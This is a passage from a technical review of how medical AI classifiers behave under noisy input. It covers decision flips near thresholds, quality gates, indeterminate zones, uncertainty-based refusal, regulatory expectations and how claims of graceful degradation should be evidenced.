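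Barreñada and colleagues accept a similar conclusion about models that disagree on individuals. They argue that clinical utility across a population is enough to justify using a model, although doctors should consider the uncertainty when they discuss treatment with a patient. The toss-up argument is convincing for a single decision about a patient whose risk really is close to the threshold, but only if the threshold reflects what that patient would want. If a hospital set the threshold to match the number of available beds, patients just below it may have a lot to lose.

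In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. A standard calculation puts his risk at 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty in the model gives 4.7%, which reverses the decision. If he is truly indifferent at 5%, he loses little either way. Riley and colleagues suggest that gathering more information may be worthwhile when the evidence is split between the two sides of a threshold.

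The argument fails when a confident score changes sharply. The woman whose photographs scored 0.01 and 0.98 had a precancerous lesion, so the two decisions were far from equally good for her. Neither score was near the threshold, so a rule that rechecks only borderline scores would have missed the problem. A report should therefore list the largest changes in individual scores, including those of patients whose scores seemed safely far from the threshold.

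Repeated testing can also turn a small risk of a false alarm into a large one. A healthy person whose score is 0.2 below the threshold has a 16% chance of a false alarm at τ = 0.2. If that person's underlying score stays the same and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five annual tests is 58%. Among all people without the disease, 43% test positive in any one year, but about 53% do at least once in five years. If a single positive result is enough to start treatment, later negative results don't undo it, so the flips no longer cancel.

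Averaging repeat measurements before applying the threshold avoids this ratchet and reduces the noise. In simulations by Chai and colleagues, a single fasting glucose test correctly classified 63% of people with impaired glucose. Averaging two or three tests raised this to about 77%, while taking the majority result of three tests raised it to 72%.

Equal expected benefit does not settle whether the treatment is fair. Two patients with the same disease and the same risk may receive different care because one moved slightly during a scan. Some clinics may accept that as unavoidable if it happens to everyone equally often, but noise is often greater in particular groups, such as patients with a tremor or those who use an older device. For a patient 0.2 from the threshold, the chance of a flip is 2.3% at τ = 0.1 and 31% at τ = 0.4. If two wards of the same hospital had those noise levels, such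 a patient would be about 13 times as likely to have their care decided by measurement error in the second ward as in the first.

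## Refusing, flagging and deferring when the input is noisy

A model that classifies every input will give bad results once the input is poor enough, even if its performance declines gradually. A safe fallback must detect when a result is no longer trustworthy and pass the patient to a more reliable form of assessment. A quality gate is meant to catch the problem before the model runs by rejecting poor input. An indeterminate zone withholds the result when the score is close to the decision threshold, and uncertainty-based refusal withholds it when the model's confidence estimate is low.

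### Measuring errors when a system can refuse

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a system that can refuse cases, because it could be nearly perfect on the cases it accepts by refusing every difficult one. Investigators usually plot a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. To draw the curve, an investigator sorts the cases from most to least certain and calculates the error rate as the system accepts more of them. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports the risk for every number of accepted images from one to 1,000. It also reports generalised risk, which counts the same errors as a share of all cases. A system that accepts 600 of 1,000 images and gets 30 of them wrong has a risk of 5% and a generalised risk of 3%.

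A model that is right 80% of the time could make no errors at 80% coverage if it refused exactly the cases it would get wrong. The closer the real curve is to this ideal, the better the refusals target errors.

For a noise test, the investigator fixes the refusal rule on separate validation data, as the thyroid study did, and then records coverage and risk at each noise level. If the rule works, coverage falls as noise rises and risk stays below the agreed limit. If coverage stays flat while risk climbs, the rule does not detect that kind of noise. The investigator should count missed patients and false alarms separately and report what happens to the patients the system refuses.

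### Quality gates

A quality gate measures a property of the input, such as the sharpness of an image or the drift in an electrocardiogram, and compares it with a limit. Input that fails is either captured again or sent to a clinician.

The right noise limit depends on what the model needs from the input. *A Model for Estimation of Noise Tolerance in ECG Parameters* (Firoozabadi, Gregg and Babaeizadeh, 2016) added recorded noise to ECGs from 103 patients at 31 levels, from 24 down to −6 dB, and found the level at which each measurement became unreliable. By its conversion formula, heart rate stayed within 5 beats per minute down to roughly 0.5 dB. The height of the ST segment, which can reveal a heart attack, needed about 7 dB to stay within 25 microvolts. A single limit for both would either discard usable heart rates or admit unreliable ST measurements.

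A gate that refuses noisy inputs reduces errors among the patients it accepts, but it does not diagnose the others. In the running example, score noise is τ = 0.3 for 90% of inputs and 1.5 for the other 10%, and the classifier misses 70 of 1,000 patients with the disease. If a gate refuses 80% of the very noisy inputs and 5% of the rest, it turns away 125 of these patients, and the classifier misses 53 of the remaining 875. The miss rate falls from 7.0% of all patients to 6.1% of those accepted. But if the clinic does nothing for the 125 refused patients, 178 go undiagnosed instead of 70.

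The refused patients may also be sicker than average. Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*, trained a network to separate clean portable ECGs from noisy ones. It accepted only 2.2% of the pure noise in PhysioNet's noise recordings as clean. It accepted 98.2% of the signal from three people with normal rhythm, but only 76.9% of the signal in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. If one recording in ten came from a patient with an arrhythmia and these rates held, those patients would account for 59% of refusals.

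Those two databases differ in more than rhythm, so some of the gap may reflect real noise. Comparisons within one database are more convincing. These are the results for some of the 34,905 ten-second ECGs in the Ningbo database:

| Rhythm or finding | Recordings | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Slow but regular rhythm | 11,919 | 92.8% |
| Normal rhythm | 6,058 | 90.6% |
| Atrial flutter | 5,164 | 67.7% |
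| ST depression | 275 | 65.5% |
| Complete right bundle branch block | 225 | 59.1% |
| Paced beats | 265 | 57.7% |
| 59 rarer abnormal rhythms | 1,445 | 51.2% |

A second database, which Mao and colleagues describe as clean, gave a similar result: the gate passed 91.0% of normal rhythms and 65.8% of recordings with atrial fibrillation. They conclude that the gate goes wrong when the shape of the heartbeat is abnormal, while a change of rate alone matters little. The training labels probably contributed, because they came from an automatic program that relied partly on matching beats to a template, and abnormal beats fit a template badly. The gate was a student project from 2022, so its pass rates are weak evidence about the best gates available now.

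More sophisticated gates could have the same problem. Han, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection*, trained a model only on clean ECGs and treated any departure from what it learned as noise. This covers artefacts that nobody has labelled, but a rare rhythm missing from the training recordings would also count as noise. Developers should therefore compare a gate's pass rates between diagnoses on clean recordings before adding noise.

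Other gates let almost everything through. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes an AI system that screened photographs of 686 eyes at a health centre in Moga, India. Human graders considered 50 of the eyes ungradable. The system refused four and gave results for the other 46. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens and can spoil a photograph even when it is retaken. The system refused none of those 21, although a patient with a cataract may need to see an eye doctor anyway.

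### An indeterminate zone around the threshold

An indeterminate zone replaces the single threshold with two limits. The clinic clears patients below the lower limit, recalls those above the upper one, and refers those in between for a second look.

In the running example with τ = 0.2, a zone that extends 0.4 on either side of the threshold covers two standard deviations of noise in each direction. The table shows its effect on 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the disease.

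| | Single threshold | Zone of ±0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease: missed outright | 53 | 22 |
| With the disease: referred | 0 | 89 |
| With the disease: recalled | 947 | 889 |
| Without the disease: cleared | 5,089 | 3,690 |
| Without the disease: referred | 0 | 2,711 |
| Without the disease: recalled | 3,911 | 2,599 |

Outright misses fall from about 5.3% to 2.2%, but the clinic refers 30% of people without the disease and 9% of those with it, or 2,800 patients in all. Only 89 of the 2,800 (3.2%) are sick, which is close to the 2.8% risk at which this clinic acts.

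Lowering the threshold by 0.4 would reduce the misses just as much, but 5,310 healthy people would then need the follow-up test. The zone is worth having only if the second look is cheaper than that test and more accurate than the score. Suppose a clinician recognises 90% of the sick patients in the zone and clears 80% of the healthy ones. There would then be 31 missed patients and about 3,140 false alarms, both well below the figures for a single threshold. If the clinic instead repeats the same measurement and averages the two scores, it still misses about 52 patients, because averaging only reduces the noise, and even a noise-free score misses 50.

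The zone nearly eliminates contradictory verdicts. With a single threshold, two measurements of the same person lead to opposite answers for 87 of 1,000 people without the disease. With the zone, only about one person in 6,500 is cleared on one measurement and recalled on the other. But because the zone has two edges, smaller changes of answer become more common, and about 164 of 1,000 people move into or out of it between measurements.

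A zone of fixed width gives little protection when the noise increases:

| Score noise τ | Missed outright (of 1,000 with the disease) | Referred (share of all patients) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 28.5% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 28.0% |
| 0.5 | 34 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 74 | 21.1% |

As the noise level τ rises from 0 to 1, misses more than triple, yet the system refers fewer patients. This happens because noise spreads the scores out, so fewer land near the threshold. A manager who watched only the referral rate would think the inputs had improved. To hold misses at 22 when τ = 1, the referral zone would have to extend 1.19 on either side of the threshold and would include 57% of all patients. The zone's width should therefore depend on the amount of noise. A single score isn't enough to estimate the noise, so the estimate has to come from a quality gate or a repeat measurement.

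### Cervical screening with three answers

Ahmed, Befano and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening*, trained a network to classify photographs of the cervix as normal, indeterminate or precancer. They had 17,013 photographs from 9,462 women. About a quarter of the women had test results between clearly normal and precancer, and these women made up the indeterminate class. Training penalised confusion between normal and precancer most heavily. Women whom the network classified as indeterminate were to have further clinical evaluation.

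The table compares four versions of the network, which differ in whether they include the middle class and whether they use Monte Carlo dropout (averaging over repeated runs with parts of the network switched off). A swing means that the network classified one photograph of a woman as normal and another of the same woman as precancer.

| Network | Pairs that swing | Precancer called normal | Normal called precancer |
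|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 12.5% | 32.2% | 20.7% |
| Two answers, dropout | 11.1% | 26.9% | 25.6% |
| Three answers | 0.95% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Three answers, dropout | 0.69% | 5.9% | 4.2% |

The middle answer, "indeterminate", accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Part of this improvement is automatic, because a woman whose result becomes "indeterminate" cannot swing between the extremes. Dropout's effect on the three-answer network is too small to interpret, because the two swing rates, 0.95% and 0.69%, appear to differ by only about two pairs of photographs.

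Ahmed and colleagues also report that only 3.4% of results were extreme misclassifications, meaning normal cases classified as precancer or the reverse. That percentage includes women whose true class was the middle one, who could not be misclassified this way. The share of precancers classified as normal is more relevant to patients. It was 5.9%, which matches 10 cases out of 171 and has a 95% interval of about 3% to 10%. The team used results from this test set to help pick the final model from ten candidates, so these figures may slightly overstate the model's performance.

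The network then performed poorly on photographs from a new smartphone. In the 2024 validation, Ahmed and colleagues found that it labelled no image as normal and that its AUC for separating precancer from the rest fell from 0.82 to 0.60. Without any normal results, no pair of photographs could swing between normal and precancer. The rate of such swings, which had looked good at 0.69%, would therefore have been zero, even though the test could no longer clear anyone. The failure was cautious in that no woman with precancer was classified as normal, but every woman would have been sent for further evaluation or treatment. Retraining with images from the phone raised the AUC to a plateau of about 0.9.

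Parham, Egemen and colleagues (2023), in *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping*, had the same experience with the same model of phone. The network's answers were nearly random until they retrained it with photographs of 40 women from each class. After that, 79% of women got the same answer from two photographs, and 2.5% swung between the extremes. Adding up the published results for 931 women gives this breakdown:

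| | Precancer | Indeterminate | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with precancer or cancer (67) | 47 | 11 | 9 |
| Other women (864) | 156 | 256 | 452 |

The network put 30% of the healthy women in the middle group, the same share as in the running example. It called nine of the 67 sick women normal, a miss rate of 13%, so having a middle group did not prevent confident errors. The retraining photographs came from the same screening programme as the test, so results might be worse at a clinic elsewhere.

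### Refusing when the model is uncertain

Uncertainty-based refusal uses a score meant to show how sure the model is. The simplest score is the highest probability the model gives to any class. Others measure how much the answer varies across several models, repeated runs with dropout, or slightly altered copies of the input. The system refuses a case when the score indicates uncertainty above a set limit.

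Different uncertainty measures can flag different patients. Brenzikofer, Monzon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Central Canal Stenosis Deep Learning Classifier*, compared two on spine scans. Predictions made with dropout varied most for patients with moderate or severe narrowing of the spinal canal, while flipping, rotating or adding noise to the scan produced the most variation for patients with little or no narrowing. The choice of measure could therefore determine whether the sicker or the healthier patients are referred to a radiologist. Much of the analysis used variation in the probability of the correct grade, which a clinic doesn't know in advance. The entropy of the predicted probabilities, which can be calculated without knowing the correct grade, was markedly higher for misclassified scans.

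A limit chosen on one set of images may not hold on another. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) set a limit intended to give 95% accuracy on the retinal photographs the system accepted, then kept it fixed.

| Test images | Accepted | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 88% | 94.7% |
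| JSIEC collection | 67% | 85.0% |
| RFMiD collection | 59% | 66.5% |

The system refused more of the unfamiliar images, as it should, but not nearly enough. On RFMiD it refused four images in ten and was still wrong about a third of the rest. These collections also have a different mix of diseases, so image quality explains only part of the drop.

Conformal prediction, a more formal approach, outputs a set of plausible labels. Its threshold is chosen on calibration cases so that the set contains the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%. An empty set amounts to a refusal. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not automatically extend to data that differ from the calibration cases. A threshold calibrated on clean inputs may therefore miss the stated rate on noisy ones.

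*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) shows the consequences on everyday photographs when the limit is set using clean images. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

| Corruption (severity out of 5) | No answer | Given an answer, true label included |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness (3) | 6% | 90% |
| Blur (3) | 27% | 68% |
| Blur (5) | 50% | 46% |
| Low contrast (5) | 76% | 22% |
| Elastic distortion (5) | 16% | 32% |

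Under severe contrast loss, the system gives no answer for three quarters of the images, which is at least a visible sign of trouble. Elastic distortion is more dangerous because the system still answers 84% of the time, but about two thirds of those answers leave out the true label. Other conformal methods list more labels when the input is noisy. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), sets grew to between 146 and 271 labels under the strongest Gaussian noise, yet one model's sets contained the right label only 53% of the time.

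Correcting a model's probabilities does not necessarily improve its refusals. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested temperature scaling, which makes probabilities less extreme by dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant. This made the probabilities more accurate but did not improve the refusals. Scaling largely preserves the ranking of cases by confidence, so at a given coverage the system refuses much the same cases. Combining several separately trained models did improve the ranking. Even so, as the corruption or shift increased, selective classifiers moved further from the ideal curve and became "over-confidently wrong".

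### Does DeepArrhythmia fail safe?

DeepArrhythmia, the heartbeat classifier, has a confidence rule but never refuses a recording. It first classifies the beats in a ten-second segment and averages its confidence over them. If the average is below a limit (0.9905 on the MIT-BIH data), it takes further measurements of each beat, generates a description of the beat's shape, and classifies the segment again. Li and colleagues argue that this routing "fails safe" because noise lowers confidence, so more of the noisy segments receive the fuller analysis.

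The fallback, however, only processes the same signal further. Noise that hides the shape of a heartbeat also corrupts further measurements of that shape, so the fallback may not keep the remaining failures minor, as a fail-safe system should. Li and colleagues warn that additional evidence can mislead the model when the signal is noisy. On VitalDB, a collection of recordings made during surgery, the version that always used the fuller analysis had a lower overall F1 than the version that never did (0.911 against 0.923). They suspect poorer signals or noisier labels were the reason.

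The noise test doesn't support the claim either, because it used only the version that always performs the fuller analysis. Its curves therefore already show how the fuller analysis performs as a fallback, including the sharp loss on ventricular beats at 6 dB. There is also little room for noise to increase use of the fallback, because the rule already sends 2,954 of 4,198 segments (70%) to it on the ordinary MIT-BIH test set.

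The noise experiment reports no confidence or routing figures at any noise level, so it doesn't test the plausible premise that noise lowers confidence. Noise made borderline scores rarer in the running example, and confidence stayed high as accuracy collapsed in the benchmark of medical image models described earlier. The paper lists noise-dependent calibration as a possible limitation. Averaging confidence across a segment can hide a single doubtful beat. If 11 beats have a confidence of 0.999 and the twelfth has 0.90, the average is 0.9908, just high enough for the segment to skip the fuller analysis.

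DeepArrhythmia is meant for reviewing completed recordings, with cardiologists available for a second reading. Sending low-confidence segments to a cardiologist would make the claim of graceful degradation much stronger. The test would then count, at each noise level, the ventricular beats the model gets wrong in the segments it does not send.

### Who sees the refused patients

Every refusal creates work for someone. The best-known field evidence is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), which studied a retinal screening system in 11 clinics in Thailand. It found a conflict between the image quality the system required and the quality the clinics could produce. According to Fudzilla, a technology news site, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, which nurses often took in poor light while screening dozens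 of patients an hour. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* quotes Beede as saying that social and environmental factors affected the nurses' workflows and the patients' experience as well as the model's performance.

In a later study of the Thai national programme, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, retina specialists also checked the images. The programme referred 31.5% of 7,651 patients, a figure that includes those with ungradable images. The specialists provided a real fallback, but one that many clinics could not afford.

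The number of refusals depends heavily on who operates the camera. MDedge reports on a US study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the specialty clinics had a trained photographer. Suppose a model refuses ungradable photographs and detects 95% of disease in the rest, and disease is equally common in both groups. If nobody follows up the refusals, the model would detect the disease in only about 55% of the primary care patients who have it.

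Published accuracy figures often omit this loss. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies of AI eye screening excluded ungradable images from their results. A recent study in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, also evaluated the system on participants with gradable images.

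A referral helps only if the patient attends. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a project in northern India where patients with ungradable images were told to visit the district hospital, as were those with disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Rwandan trial in which 51.5% of patients attended their referral when they got the AI result immediately, and 39.6% did when they had to wait for a human grader. Those patients had been told that they met the criteria for referral, and fewer might attend if told that their photograph was too poor to read. Even at the higher rate, only about 46 of the 89 sick patients in the running example's indeterminate zone would reach the clinician.

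## What a claim of graceful degradation should have to show

A developer who says a medical classifier degrades gracefully can usually choose the type of noise, its level and how much loss of performance is acceptable. Regulators and journals ask for some of the right evidence, but none of the main documents sets a pass mark for performance under noise. Developers should therefore have to provide stronger test evidence when they promise more about what happens to patients.

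### What regulators and journals ask for now

The most detailed advice is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell an AI device. The FDA had not published the final version by October 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the guidance on the B-list, for lower-priority documents, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it has moved up to the top priorities for the following 12 months. Even the final version will contain only nonbinding recommendations.

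FDA draft guidance recommends that manufacturers assess how well a model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its input, in as much depth as the risk warrants. Where feasible, they should also measure repeatability (how closely results agree when the same operator measures the same patient again with the same device) and reproducibility (how closely they agree across operators and devices). The draft lists random noise among the disturbances that can affect an image classifier, especially an app that uses a phone's camera. It also acknowledges that repeatability and reproducibility studies aren't feasible for some devices. Repeated X-rays expose patients to radiation, and a monitor that tracks a changing patient in real time never measures the same true value twice.

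The FDA suggests summarising repeat measurements by the standard deviation and coefficient of variation of the score. Neither measures how many decisions change, and the coefficient of variation can mislead when the score is a probability. In the running example with τ = 0.2, the estimated risk of a patient at the threshold (2.8%) has a coefficient of variation of about 35%. The coefficient is about 4% for a patient with a risk of 90%, although the score noise is the same. A manufacturer could therefore lower the average coefficient of variation by testing more patients who are obviously ill.

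The FDA's draft gives stronger advice on quality gates. Because a gate may reject difficult cases along with poor images, the draft recommends reporting how many cases are rejected and repeating the analysis as if the model had failed on all of them. The gate described earlier rejected 125 of 1,000 patients with the disease. Sensitivity was 94% among the patients it accepted, but falls to 82% if the rejected patients are counted as missed.

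American standards for electrocardiogram analysis have included a noise test since the 1990s. Moody's *Evaluating ECG Analyzers* explains the 1998 editions of two of them: EC57, on testing algorithms that detect abnormal rhythms, and EC38, on portable recorders. Both require the 12 noisy recordings in the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database, so they fix both the kind and the levels of noise. Under both standards, a device that stops analysing when the signal is poor marks these periods, and the evaluation software counts the heartbeats missed during them separately from other missed beats, so a manufacturer can't hide missed beats by having the device pause.

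Few academic papers follow these standards, according to *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025). EC57 also does not specify how to divide the recordings between training and testing, and many studies have put heartbeats from the same patient in both. This inflates accuracy on clean data, so any degradation curve starts too high.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do so, but doesn't define "appropriate". According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others. The later date is meant for AI in products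 that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for papers that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. Authors who follow it report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe how users should assess and handle poor or missing input. That last item is close to the idea of a safe fallback, but authors can satisfy it by describing a procedure without testing it.

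| Document | Status | Noise levels | Pass mark under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Draft, not binding | None | None; manufacturers should set and justify their own |
| EC57 and EC38 (1998 editions) | Technical standards | Six, from 24 to −6 dB | None; EC38 requires only that manufacturers report the results |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with the high-risk duties postponed | None | None |
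| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting checklist | None | None |

### A specification for each task

General rules can't list the disturbances that matter for every device. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, argue that developers should write their own list for each task before testing. Foundation models are large models that can do many different tasks, so "robust" means little until someone names the task. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 such models in biomedicine and found that 31% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, given for 33%, was similar performance on several datasets, which is weak evidence because the differences between the datasets are usually unknown. Only 6% had been tested on deliberately shifted data, and 10% on data from an outside site.

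A robustness specification, in their sense, pairs the ways input is likely to deteriorate with the aspect of performance that needs protection. In one of their examples, a program that drafts reports on magnetic resonance scans should cope with scanners from the four largest vendors, common imaging artefacts, and typing errors in the instructions, and it may refuse a scan whose quality is too low. Such a list is a better starting point than an arbitrary amount of pixel noise because a radiologist could read it and notice what is missing.

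The examples are still too vague to use as tests. They describe the program as "extensively tested" under each condition, without saying how bad an artefact may be or how many findings the program may miss. Xian and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for giving too little detail to guide tests in particular fields, and their own examples also lack detail, though less severely. For the classifier that combines age, creatinine and blood pressure, a complete entry would state that adding a blood pressure error with a standard deviation of 9 mmHg must not lower sensitivity at the clinic's threshold by more than 2 percentage points.

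### Evidence for each kind of claim

The table lists the claims in order of how much evidence they need, from least to most. A claim of bounded harm needs its own evidence plus the evidence for a gradual decline, and a claim of safe failure needs all the evidence listed.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance declines gradually | The kind of noise and where it enters | Equal amounts of different noise do different damage | Tolerance of white noise taken as tolerance of a loose electrode |
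| | Levels based on real measurement error | A fraction of the spread between patients has no fixed clinical meaning | "0.5 SD" taken as ordinary variation |
| | One frozen model and threshold | Retraining or re-tuning at each level hides losses | A retrained model's curve taken as a forecast for the model on sale |
| | Intervals that resample patients | Extra noise draws don't add patients | A narrow band around the curve taken as certainty about new patients |
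| Harmful errors stay bounded | A loss limit set beforehand | Any result can look acceptable afterwards | "Only 4 points" taken as harmless |
| | Sensitivity and specificity at the working threshold | The AUC ignores the threshold | A steady AUC taken as a steady number of missed patients |
| | Calibration at each level | Noise makes predicted risks too extreme | A predicted risk of 1% taken at face value |
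| | Flip rates, by direction | Opposite changes cancel in averages | Stable specificity taken as stable decisions |
| | Results by class and subgroup | Common classes and large groups dominate averages | An overall figure applied to rare heartbeats or to patients with a tremor |
| The system fails safely | Proof that it detects bad input | Confidence can stay high when accuracy collapses | The existence of a warning taken as proof that it works |
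| | Who receives the refused cases, and their outcomes | Refusal doesn't diagnose anyone | Accuracy among accepted patients taken as accuracy for all |
| | Results beyond the intended range | A curve can steepen just after its last point | "Never collapsed" taken to cover noise that nobody tested |

A gradual decline is the easiest claim to support because the evidence may need no new patients, but it provides little information about any one patient. Suppose each X-ray in a test set becomes unreadable suddenly, at its own level of blur. Average accuracy still falls smoothly because the X-rays fail at different levels. A smooth curve can rule out a sudden drop in the average only if the tested levels are close together, so an investigator should add levels wherever the curve falls fastest.

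The FDA also recommends recording which version of the model the manufacturer tested and how it differs from the version on sale. A software update can change how the input is filtered or resized without changing the model itself, so the degradation curve measured before the update may no longer apply.

For a claim of bounded harm to pass, the unfavourable end of the confidence interval has to be within the limit. The FDA similarly says that a main analysis should not normally rely on an estimate without accounting for its uncertainty. Passing is harder when the claim covers several subgroups. If a model truly meets the limit and has a 90% chance of showing it in each of five independent groups, it has only a 59% chance of passing in all five. Claiming success only in the groups that passed risks a false claim. If the true loss in every group is exactly at the limit, and each test has a 2.5%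 chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one false pass is about 12%. The protocol should specify in advance which groups the claim will cover.

The FDA's suggested subgroups include hospital, make of equipment, skill of the user, age, sex and race. If the developer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the study needs enough patients from that subgroup to support it. Otherwise the FDA accepts a smaller number of patients that gives some context.

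A system that fails safely may stop abruptly, but it still needs the earlier evidence, because only the error rates show whether it stopped soon enough. Showing that the system detects bad inputs also requires testing it on a reasonable number of them. If a quality gate refuses all 60 unreadable recordings in a test, about 5% of such recordings could still get through in practice.

Refused patients can differ from the rest. Moody notes that physical activity is associated with both noise in the ECG and a shortage of blood to the heart. Discarding noisy signals would therefore probably bias a test of a device that detects such shortages, because the discarded recordings could be the ones made during a shortage. Researchers should follow refused patients to a diagnosis where possible and report the worst case for the others.

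The investigator should keep raising the noise beyond the intended range until the system refuses nearly everything. If it keeps answering after its errors have passed the limit, it doesn't fail safely. The indeterminate zone of fixed width would fail this test, because as noise increased it referred fewer patients and missed more.

### Where pass marks come from

A pass mark can be based on the consequences for patients or on the results of the models under test. Only the first kind can show that a loss of performance is acceptable.

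Suppose the clinic in the running example sees 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 have the disease. Testing everyone would mean 9,000 unnecessary tests. Without added noise, the model reduces this to 3,900, so it avoids 5,100 tests, but it misses 50 patients with the disease. The clinic considers a missed patient as bad as about 34 unnecessary tests, so the 50 misses offset about 1,700 of the avoided tests. The model's net advantage over testing everyone is therefore about 3,400 tests.

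The clinicians then decide that poor measurements may reduce that advantage by at most a quarter, or about 850 tests. Noise large enough to do this would add about 70 false alarms, so the limit allows about 23 more missed patients. Rounding down gives a limit of 20 more missed patients per 1,000 with the disease, a loss of 2 percentage points in sensitivity.

The limit also determines how much error the instruments can have. With ordinary creatinine error added, the model reaches the limit when the added error in blood pressure has a standard deviation of about 16 mmHg. With no other added error, it reaches the limit when the laboratory reads every creatinine result about 0.11 mg/dL too low. A nurse or a laboratory manager can check those figures without knowing anything about the model. The choice of a quarter is still a judgement, but clinicians and patients can see and dispute it.

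In *ASD-Bench*, Singh, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared 17 models that predict the result of a ten-question autism screening questionnaire in children, adolescents and adults. They reversed some answers, added Gaussian noise, or deleted the most important answers, and calculated a robustness score as one minus the average loss of accuracy. They rated scores of at least 0.88 green, scores from 0.82 to 0.88 yellow, and lower scores red.

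They justified the bands by a gap in their results. According to the paper, models with green scores lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, while those with red scores lost more than 20. The published table has exceptions. On adolescents, a tuned version of XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had a green score of 0.924 but lost 15 points under Gaussian noise. Its better results with the other disturbances had raised the average.

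The gap may also have a trivial cause. The questionnaire answers are coded as 0 or 1, so Gaussian noise turns about half of the 1s into numbers slightly below 1. Software that treats anything below 1 as a 0 would misread all of those answers, however small the noise. This might explain why tuned XGBoost and two transformer networks each lost exactly 24.3 points on adults, while the random forests lost nothing. The bands would then partly reflect differences in how the programs round. The reversed answers imitate real mistakes much better than Gaussian noise does, because real respondents tick the wrong box.

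Singh and colleagues also did not use the bands to choose which models to recommend. For general use with children, they recommend tuned XGBoost, although its score of 0.815 is in the red band and it lost 34 points under Gaussian noise. Judging by its F1 score, it would then have been right about 55% of the time, while calling every child positive would have been right about 60% of the time. They defend the model by citing a robustness score of 0.837, which is its score on adults. For noisy settings, they more sensibly recommend a random forest, which lost less than half a point under the same noise and was almost as good on clean data.

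The paper's limit for calibration has a similar weakness, because it depends on which models are included. The expected calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and Singh and colleagues treat values above 0.12 as critical. They chose 0.12 because it was about one standard deviation above the average of the observed values and close to a gap between good and bad models. The standard-deviation rule gives a limit of about 0.15 when applied to all the published values, but 0.09 without the two AdaBoost models, which had by far the worst calibration overall. Tuned XGBoost's error of 0.106 on adolescents would pass under the first limit and fail under the second.

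When the paper rejects AdaBoost, it also cites a clinical limit of 0.05. None of the 17 models met that limit for adolescents.

Bands drawn from results are fine for sorting models within one study, and Singh and colleagues describe their findings as proof of concept. Their paper also includes a separate measure that is the start of a better pass mark. It treats a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm, although clinicians did not choose the weights. The robustness score counts both errors equally.

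### A weak claim and its rewrite

This claim about the running example is accurate but almost useless:

> The classifier degrades gracefully. With Gaussian noise of 0.5 SD on every input, its AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

The claim relies on unrealistic errors in age and doesn't show that missed patients rose from 50 to 71 per 1,000 with the disease, which exceeds the clinic's limit. A reader also can't tell how many patients were in the test or whether the developer adjusted the model between noise levels.

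A study designed around the clinic's limit could support this version instead:

> We tested the frozen model at its fixed threshold on 3,200 patients with a regular heartbeat, 320 of whom had the disease. We added random errors to each patient's systolic blood pressure (standard deviation 9 mmHg) and creatinine (5.8%), about as large as the errors already present in routine measurements, and repeated this 20 times. Sensitivity fell from 95.0% to 94.3%. The loss of 0.7 percentage points (95% interval: a gain of 0.3 to a loss of 1.7) was within the 2-point limit we had set beforehand. Specificity fell from 56.7% to 56.4%, and the calibration slope was 0.93. The decision changed for 2.4% of patients with the disease and 8.6% of those without it. We added errors of 18 mmHg in a separate group with an irregular heartbeat, whose blood pressure readings vary more, and sensitivity fell by about 2.5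 points. Our claim does not cover that group. The software does not check the quality of its input, and we have not tested larger errors.

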